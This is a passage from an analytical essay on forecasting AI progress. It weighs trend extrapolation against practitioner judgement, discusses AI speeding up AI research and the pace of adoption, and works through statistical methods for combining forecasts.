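The people developing a new method can know about it before it affects any trend. Their descriptions of what is coming deserve more trust than their dates, since the builders of new chess machines tended to predict dates several years too early. At a meeting summarised by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker defended extrapolating straight lines on a logarithmic scale as a default, because such lines have held through large changes in scale. He acknowledged that another major invention could steepen the line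 and slower growth in inputs could flatten it.

### When people can change the result

Lockdowns ended the early growth of COVID-19, and a change in Chinese payment rules ended the growth of solar installations. Nobody could have predicted either from the trend lines alone, but people who followed the policy debate at least knew that a change was possible.

AI companies can choose what to improve, so a practitioner who knows which tests a company is working on has useful information about next year's scores. Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their recent training at such conditions, although the record was too short to be sure. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check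 answers automatically and reward correct ones during training. Some AI company employees have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified.

Governments and companies could also deliberately slow AI progress. Lifland and colleagues make their latest forecasts conditional on no such slowdown being substantial. Experts on AI policy can judge whether that condition will hold better than people who train models or extrapolate trends.

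### Measured results and judged ones

Forecasters could agree on what had happened in sequencing and chess because sequencing had a cost in dollars and chess games had a winner. AI Digest's respondents did better on benchmark scores, which are also measured, than on OpenAI's risk ratings, which relied on the company's own judgement. Epoch AI thinks that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from.

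When a threshold depends on judgement, people can disagree about whether it has already been crossed, as well as when it will be. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires AI to have plausibly made overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In its filing for a share listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

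A vague probability causes the same trouble. Redwood Research notes that some of Anthropic's statements about powerful AI by early 2027 sound like a chance above 50%, while in others Anthropic says only that it "could" happen. When the outcome is a matter of judgement, knowing how the judge is likely to decide may help a forecaster more than technical knowledge.

### What extrapolation can and cannot do

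Sarma and colleagues credit extrapolation with relying on observable data. Researchers can also use trends to test explanations of progress, and compare several trends to see whether they agree. The review cites *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's error falls by a predictable fraction each time its training compute or data doubles. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude.

But extrapolation assumes that trends will continue, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It is also unclear how well benchmark scores or training error track general intelligence. Scores can rise because test questions have leaked into the training data. Once companies treat a score as a target, it also becomes a worse measure of the underlying ability (*Goodhart's law*).

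The review is right about any single trend line, but a well-built trend model can allow for surprises by widening its range based on past errors, as Farmer and Lafond did. A weakness of trend models also doesn't automatically favour experts. Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern, from a limited set of old forecasts, in which people placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked.

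### AI that does AI research

AI is starting to do the research that improves AI, which makes the pace of progress unusually hard to forecast. Past trends come from a period when people did nearly all of that research. If AI takes over much of it, the trends may no longer hold, and no practitioner has lived through such a change. Anthropic's staff have the most relevant experience, but only of the early stages.

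METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is the best evidence so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

Cotra argues that doubling the overall speed of AI progress requires a far larger increase in how fast researchers work. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each used to supply half, and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model that gives labour and experiments equal importance, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output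 takes nine times the labour.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI would have had to speed up researchers' work four- to ninefold. She raises this to perhaps tenfold because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, but people have overestimated AI's help before, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's figure is also sensitive to METR's estimate. METR would not be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast, in which case the same calculation with equal shares gives a speed-up of about 2.6, before the allowance for harder discoveries.

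The argument for further acceleration is that better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

Cotra's own model also includes the main arguments for a slowdown. Experiments need computing power, which AI researchers can't produce by thinking faster. And because discoveries get harder, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the current pace. Sarma and colleagues point out that automating research may be necessary just to maintain the old rate of progress, so it won't necessarily increase that rate. The essay *METR Time Horizons* suggests that if recent gains came from rapidly expanding reinforcement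 learning, companies could probably continue that expansion for little more than a year.

Which source to favour depends largely on whether AI can do the parts of research that need judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When their project asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR made these observations in September, before finishing its larger study of Anthropic.

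The effect on forecast dates is large. In a hypothetical case, progress now runs at twice its old speed, and a forecaster wants to know how long it will take to make as much progress as ten years at the old speed would have brought.

| What happens to the speed | Time needed |
|---|---|
| It rises by half after each old year's worth of progress | 1.5 years |
| It stays at twice the old speed | 5 years |
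| It returns to the old speed after one old year's worth | 9.5 years |

All three cases start from the same present speed, so even a perfect measurement of it would not tell a forecaster which to expect.

Forecasters also have to decide how capable an AI must be before it can replace people. The AI Futures Project has used METR's time horizon to forecast when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought this required, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says it's unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. The project now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but this too requires a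 judgement about how large a speedup is enough.

### Adoption and jobs

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. In medicine, for example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from 12 years to nine, and even instant discovery could not bring it below eight. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want to study how regulators could make trials faster.

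On this view, the best practitioners to ask about the speed of adoption are the people who approve, buy, insure and use an AI system, not those who build it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but performed much worse in hospitals. A nurse or hospital manager could have checked whether its alarms arrived in time to be useful.

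Practitioners have biases too. Managers may describe rules as permanent because they have always worked under them, and workers have a motive to doubt that a machine can replace them. Chess players also underestimated computers. A hospital manager is therefore a better source on next year's budget and approvals than on whether AI will ever replace radiologists.

Effects on jobs are harder still to forecast, because no employer sees the whole labour market. A firm can say how many people it plans to hire, but not whether those it turns away will find work elsewhere. Economists can see that in payroll data, but only after it has happened. Sarma and colleagues cite a Danish study that found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024, before companies had today's AI agents. They also describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which GPT-4 helped consultants do more and better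 work on tasks within its abilities, but made their work worse on other tasks. The effect on employment therefore depends on which tasks employers hand over to AI and on how capable it is.

The strongest objection to predictions of slow adoption is that a sufficiently capable AI might remove the obstacles itself, for example by learning how each organisation works and adapting to it. Past technologies could not do that, so their slow spread is only partial evidence that AI will spread slowly. AI companies' revenue grew faster in 2025 than even enthusiasts had forecast, which shows rapid adoption by paying customers, although a company can buy AI long before it reorganises its work around it.

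### Matching the question to the source

The table applies these features to common types of AI forecast. "Strength" describes how good the evidence is for preferring that source.

| Question | Favoured source | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing over several years | Trend modellers | Hindcasts on technology costs, including transistors | Fairly strong |
| Benchmark score in 12 months, well above its floor | Trend modellers, using a logistic scale near the ceiling | AI Digest's survey; Humanity's Last Exam | Moderate |
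| Benchmark score in 12 months, near zero | Practitioners who know the tasks | Failure of straight lines on the Remote Labor Index | Weak |
| AI chip sales next year | Practitioners who make and buy chips | Short-range forecasts of solar installations | Weak to moderate |
| What a new method will make possible | Practitioners of that method, but not for exact dates | Genome sequencing; chess and Go | Moderate |
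| When an industry will adopt AI | Practitioners in that industry | Radiology; the sepsis tool | Moderate |
| Total effect on jobs | Neither; economists can measure it as it happens | Little relevant history | Weak |
| Date AI can replace the best AI researchers | Neither | No precedent | Very weak |

To predict a benchmark score 12 months ahead, a forecaster should start with the recent trend and check how close the score is to its ceiling. For Humanity's Last Exam, this gives 87% to 93% in November 2027, depending on how many questions are flawed. A practitioner could improve the forecast by finding the flawed questions or by revealing that companies have stopped trying to raise the score. Neither would change the forecast much, because the score is already 74.2%.

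AI chip sales next year depend on orders and factory plans that companies have mostly made already. Suppose sales have doubled every year, which implies ten million chips next year, but factories can make only eight million. A chip maker knows about that limit, while a trend modeller may not. Solar specialists were fairly accurate a few months ahead, but BloombergNEF missed most of the 2026 fall in installations when it forecast a year ahead. A few large buyers or a new export rule could change chip sales just as suddenly.

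Nobody has earned deference on when AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2027 is a serious possibility because measured progress has sped up, but it depends on that acceleration continuing, on AI learning to do open-ended research, and on a judgement about when human researchers are no longer needed. New measurements at Anthropic could help show whether the acceleration is continuing. In the invented example, compounding would raise the speed of progress from two to three times the old rate within six months. METR's uncertainty already runs from 1.3 to 3, so it would need much more precise measurements to detect that change.

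## How should the two kinds of forecast be combined?

When neither practitioners nor outsiders deserve full deference, a forecaster can combine their forecasts. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, basing the weights on each set's past errors, and found that the combination could be more accurate than either set alone. Their method also shows exactly when the second forecast adds nothing and the forecaster should defer to the first.

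### The least-error weights

Suppose two sources forecast the same quantity, and neither is too high or too low on average. Their typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if one source's miss reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss together. If source 1 gets a weight of w, the average squared error of the combined forecast is:

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

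The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* give the calculus that finds the lowest point of this expression, which is at:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

In an invented example, a trend modeller extends METR's time horizon at one doubling every seven months and expects 4 doublings in the next 28 months, with a typical error of 1 doubling. Practitioners expect 6, with a typical error of 1.5. If their errors are unrelated, each forecast should be weighted by the inverse of its squared typical error. The trend then gets 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of the weight, and the combined forecast is 4.6 doublings.

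| Correlation of errors | Weight on the trend | Combined forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 4.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 4.3 | 0.98 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 124% | 3.5 | 0.98 |

If the practitioners' errors are unrelated to the trend modeller's, including the practitioners improves the combined forecast even though they are less accurate, because some of the errors cancel out. Most of that benefit is lost when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

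The trend forecast should get all the weight when the correlation between the two sources' errors, ρ, equals σ₁/σ₂, which here is 1/1.5, or 0.67. This happens, for example, if the practitioners read the trend modeller's chart and add hunches that have nothing to do with the outcome. Their forecast then contains all of the trend's error plus unrelated noise, so mixing it in adds noise without cancelling any of that error. Only the more accurate source can get all the weight under this condition, because a correlation can't exceed 1. Two equally accurate sources get half the weight each, however strongly their errors are correlated, unless they always give the same forecast.

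At still higher correlations, the practitioners get a negative weight. Their errors tend to be larger versions of the trend modeller's, so their higher forecast is a sign that both are too high, and the best combined forecast falls below 4. Using a negative weight would be unwise without a very good estimate of ρ. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which weights kept at zero or above did at least as well as a simple average.

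### Sources that read the same charts

Most AI practitioners have seen METR's chart, so they probably make some of the same errors as the trend modeller. If their forecasts are just the trend plus noise, they should get no weight. But if practitioners also use evidence of their own, the best combined forecast can be further from the trend than their average forecast.

*Combining Forecasts* (Wallis, 2011) explains why a simple average gives too much weight to information that forecasters share. In its model, every forecaster has the same public information and some private information. Suppose nine engineers all see the same chart, which points to 4 doublings. Each also has independent evidence from her own laboratory that is as reliable as the chart, so she gives the two equal weight. If the laboratory evidence points to 8 doublings on average, the engineers' average forecast is 6. That average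 gives the chart half the weight, though it is only one of ten equally reliable pieces of evidence. Counting each piece once gives (4 + 9 × 8)/10, or 7.6 doublings.

The engineers' evidence might not be independent, though. If all nine work at one company and have seen the same experiment, they share one piece of private evidence, and 6 is the right answer. With a trend of 4 and a panel average of 6, the right forecast could therefore be 4, 6 or 7.6, depending on what the panel knows that isn't in the chart. It could help to ask practitioners in a survey what they would forecast from their own evidence alone, although they may find it hard to set aside a chart they have already seen.

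The gain from correcting for shared information may be modest. Wallis describes a study in which Christopher Crowe adjusted the average forecasts of economic growth in 38 countries. His correction would have reduced the typical error by about 5% in 2007 and 2008.

### When the weights are guesswork

Bates and Granger's weights depend on the size of each source's errors, the correlation between them, and any bias, none of which is well known for AI. The example assumed for convenience that the trend's typical error was 1 doubling. If METR's series is as volatile as the pattern in technology costs implies, and the modeller has seven years of data, the typical error over 28 months is about 2.3 doublings. If the two sources' errors are uncorrelated, that change alone cuts the trend's weight from 69% to about 30%.

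Correlations are even harder to estimate. Suppose both sources had forecast the same eight past questions, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.3 to 0.9. With the original typical errors of 1 and 1.5, the trend's weight could be anywhere from 65% to about 160%. Wang and colleagues report that in large comparisons, methods that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to estimate them.

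Forecasters should also correct any bias before they choose weights. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists this correction as the first step in Bates and Granger's procedure. If practitioners' forecasts have averaged one doubling too many, their forecast of 6 doublings becomes 5. But the right correction for AI is unclear, because company heads have tended to predict dates that were too early, while the researchers in Katja Grace's 2022 survey gave dates that were too late.

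Equal weights avoid most of these estimates and limit the harm from favouring the wrong source. Suppose one source has a typical error of 1 and the other 1.5, their errors are unrelated, and the forecaster isn't sure which source is which. Giving 69% of the weight to the better source produces a typical error of 0.83, but giving it to the worse source produces 1.08. Equal weights produce 0.90 either way. The forecaster must be more than 75% sure which source is better for the 69% weighting to beat equal weights on average squared error.

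Simple averages have a strong record in practice too. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson found that simple averages beat more sophisticated weights so often that they named the pattern the "forecast combination puzzle", as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes Bates and Granger's optimal weights as performing poorly. In the M4 competition, which compared methods on many data series, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series. Pooling forecasts also helped in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

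Averaging would have worked for genome sequencing as well. In early 2004, the trend line pointed to $2.2 million per genome in January 2009, and the US genome institute's target was $100,000. Their average on a logarithmic scale is about $470,000, twice the actual cost of $232,735. For January 2014, the same method gives about $13,000, against an actual $4,008. Both times the average was slightly closer than the institute's target and far closer than the trend line, because the target was too low and the line too high. (The trend line is a reconstruction, so this is an illustration and not a recorded success.)

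With three or more sources, a forecaster can use the median instead of the mean (with two, the mean and median are the same). If three sources forecast 4, 6 and 20 doublings, the mean is 10 but the median is 6, because one extreme forecast affects the median less. Wang and colleagues find little agreement on whether means or medians are more accurate in general.

Averaging doesn't help when all the forecasts err in the same direction. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, almost all the forecasts of energy costs were too high, whichever method produced them. If the forecasts are 4 and 6 doublings and the true answer is 8, any average will be at least two doublings too low. A simple average also gives a source with a bad record as much weight as one with a good record. In the first example, a simple average is less accurate than the trend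 alone once the correlation rises above 0.25.

Another reasonable way to use past performance is to combine experts' uncertainty ranges instead of their single best guesses, giving more weight to experts whose past ranges were accurate. The magazine Resources recommends this, and reports that some experts' 90% ranges contain the truth less than 10% of the time, while other experts' ranges are reliable. An AI survey could collect a record of accuracy by asking each panelist for ranges on questions that will be settled within months. Weights based on that record would best suit forecasts a few months ahead.

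### Adding a possible break to the trend

The two kinds of forecast often draw on different information, whereas a weighted average treats them as measurements of the same thing with different errors. CMCC points out that experts can use information that is not yet widely available, while trend models are built on the assumption that the past rate of change is the best guide to the future. This suggests using the trend as the default forecast and asking practitioners to estimate how likely something is to break it and how large the change would be.

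Suppose the trend again implies 4 doublings in 28 months, but practitioners say there is a 30% chance that a new training method will work, in which case there will be 8. If the time horizon starts at three hours, it will reach 48 hours, a little over a working week, if the method fails, and 768 hours, or between four and five working months, if it works. The mean is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8, or 5.2 doublings. This describes the practitioners' expectations poorly, because it corresponds to about 110 hours, which matches neither outcome. The mean also depends on the units, since averaging the hours instead gives 264.

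The full distribution avoids this problem. Let each scenario have a typical error of 1 doubling, with errors that follow a bell curve. The combined distribution then has two humps, a large one around 4 and a smaller one around 8. Its variance is:

1 + 0.7 × (4 − 5.2)² + 0.3 × (8 − 5.2)² = 4.36

The 1 comes from the uncertainty within each scenario, and the other terms come from the distance between the scenarios. The standard deviation is therefore about 2.1 doublings, about twice as large as in either scenario alone.

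Suppose a government would need a new system for testing AI models if the time horizon doubled seven times or more. The chance of that is 25% under the two-humped distribution, but about 4% under a forecast that keeps only the mean and adds the usual error of 1 doubling. If preparing costs $10 million and being unprepared costs $100 million, preparing is worthwhile when the chance is above 10%, so a government that relied on the second forecast would wrongly decide not to prepare.

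How a forecaster merges the distributions matters for the same reason. Wallis compares a *linear pool*, which averages the probabilities in each distribution, with a *logarithmic pool*, which multiplies the distributions after raising each to the power of its weight. In this example, the logarithmic pool produces a single bell curve centred on 5.2 with a typical error of 1, which gives the misleading 4%. The logarithmic pool has advantages when two people are estimating the same quantity, but here the method will either work or not, so the linear pool is the right choice.

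With this approach, forecasters can also calculate how much to revise their forecast when news arrives. Suppose the break would double the usual pace of progress from the start. After seven months, the horizon would be expected to double once under the default and twice under the break. If the typical forecast error over seven months is half a doubling and the horizon doubles twice, that result is 7.4 times as likely under the break as under the default. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a break rises from 30% to 76%.

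That calculation assumes no measurement error, but METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies an error of about 0.9 doublings. With that much error, the chance of a break rises only to about 40%. A forecaster who wants to react quickly therefore needs other evidence, such as whether the new method has beaten the old one in a direct test.

Forecasters can easily count the same risk twice when they combine the two forecasts. Farmer and Lafond's error range already includes the ordinary breaks in trend that occurred in past technologies. Adding a separate 30% chance of a break makes sense only if practitioners have a specific reason to expect one, such as an unreleased model or a factory about to close.

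Asking about slowdowns is also important. If practitioners see a 10% chance that a chip shortage will hold progress to 2 doublings, and the default is given the remaining 60% probability, the mean falls only from 5.2 to 5.0. A company that has borrowed money to build data centres would care about that 10% chance far more than the change in the mean suggests.

The 30% is the weakest number here, because practitioners' records on breaks are mixed. The genome institute correctly expected a new type of machine to cut costs 100-fold, but Simon and Newell expected a computer to become chess champion 30 years before one did. Survey organisers could test the calibration of such judgements by asking for many of them, each with a deadline and a clear definition of a break.

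### Asking practitioners easier questions

Savage and colleagues (2021) proposed going back and forth between technical experts and people who study adoption and public policy. In their pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on adoption and policy gave wider ranges than those who received no help. This is encouraging because experts' ranges are usually too narrow. But forecasters may also widen their ranges because they have become less sure without becoming better informed, so accuracy needs to be tested separately.

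The other approach is to stop asking experts for the forecast at all. In *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024) studied how much cheaper machines that remove CO₂ from the air might become. These machines have too little history for a trend line, so they estimated experience rates from the complexity and customisation of the components.

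Suppose a machine costs $100, with $60 for standard fans and $40 for equipment designed for each site. If similar standard parts have become 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, and similar custom parts 5% cheaper, then after three doublings the fans would cost $31 and the custom equipment $34, for a total of $65. This forecast relies on an expert only to describe today's machine, and the rates come from past data.

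Sievert and colleagues' method did well when tested on solar and wind power, but the test was done in hindsight. People who rate solar panels as simple and standardised may be partly influenced by knowing how cheap the panels became.

In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt applied a version of the method to a case whose outcome is not yet known. The International Energy Agency had used expert elicitation to project that geothermal power could become up to 80% cheaper by 2035. But in data going back to 1950, costs rose about 20% with each doubling of the world's geothermal capacity. Even if costs fell 18% per doubling, as the researchers estimate for the United States, an 80% reduction would take about eight doublings.

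New drilling methods might change that, so Mueller and colleagues asked 11 experts to rate two of them alongside the existing technology. On a scale from 1 to 3, existing plants scored 2.0 for complexity and 2.4 for customisation. Systems that crack hot rock to let water through scored 2.5 and 2.4, and sealed underground loops scored 2.4 and 2.2. Neither was clearly simpler or more standardised than existing plants, so the researchers don't expect the rapid worldwide cost declines seen in solar power. The agency's experts took a very different view of the same technology, and costs in 2035 will be a good test of both views.

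AI practitioners could answer similar questions about a type of task that AI can't yet do well:

- Can a computer check whether the answer is right, or does a person have to judge it?
- Does one attempt take minutes or months, and what does it cost?
- How many steps have to go right in a row?
- How much would a system need adapting for each new customer?
- Did recent gains come from something that companies can keep expanding, or from a one-off change?

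These questions are about current systems, which practitioners work with every day and get quick feedback on. A trend modeller could ask people to rate older benchmarks in the same way, ideally without telling them how fast scores rose. The modeller could then look up the growth rates of the benchmarks most like the new task.

A reference set of this kind would help most when scores on a new benchmark are near zero and don't yet show a useful trend. On the log-odds scale, scores have risen by about 1.9 a year on Humanity's Last Exam and about 3.1 a year on the Remote Labor Index. Starting from 5%, scores on a new benchmark would reach 26% after a year at the slower rate and just over half at the faster one. Practitioners could say which of the two benchmarks the new one resembles more, but two are far too few to show whether that resemblance predicts how fast scores will rise. Sievert and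 colleagues could use decades of cost data on mature technologies. Most AI benchmarks stop being useful within a couple of years, so the modeller would need to include many retired ones.
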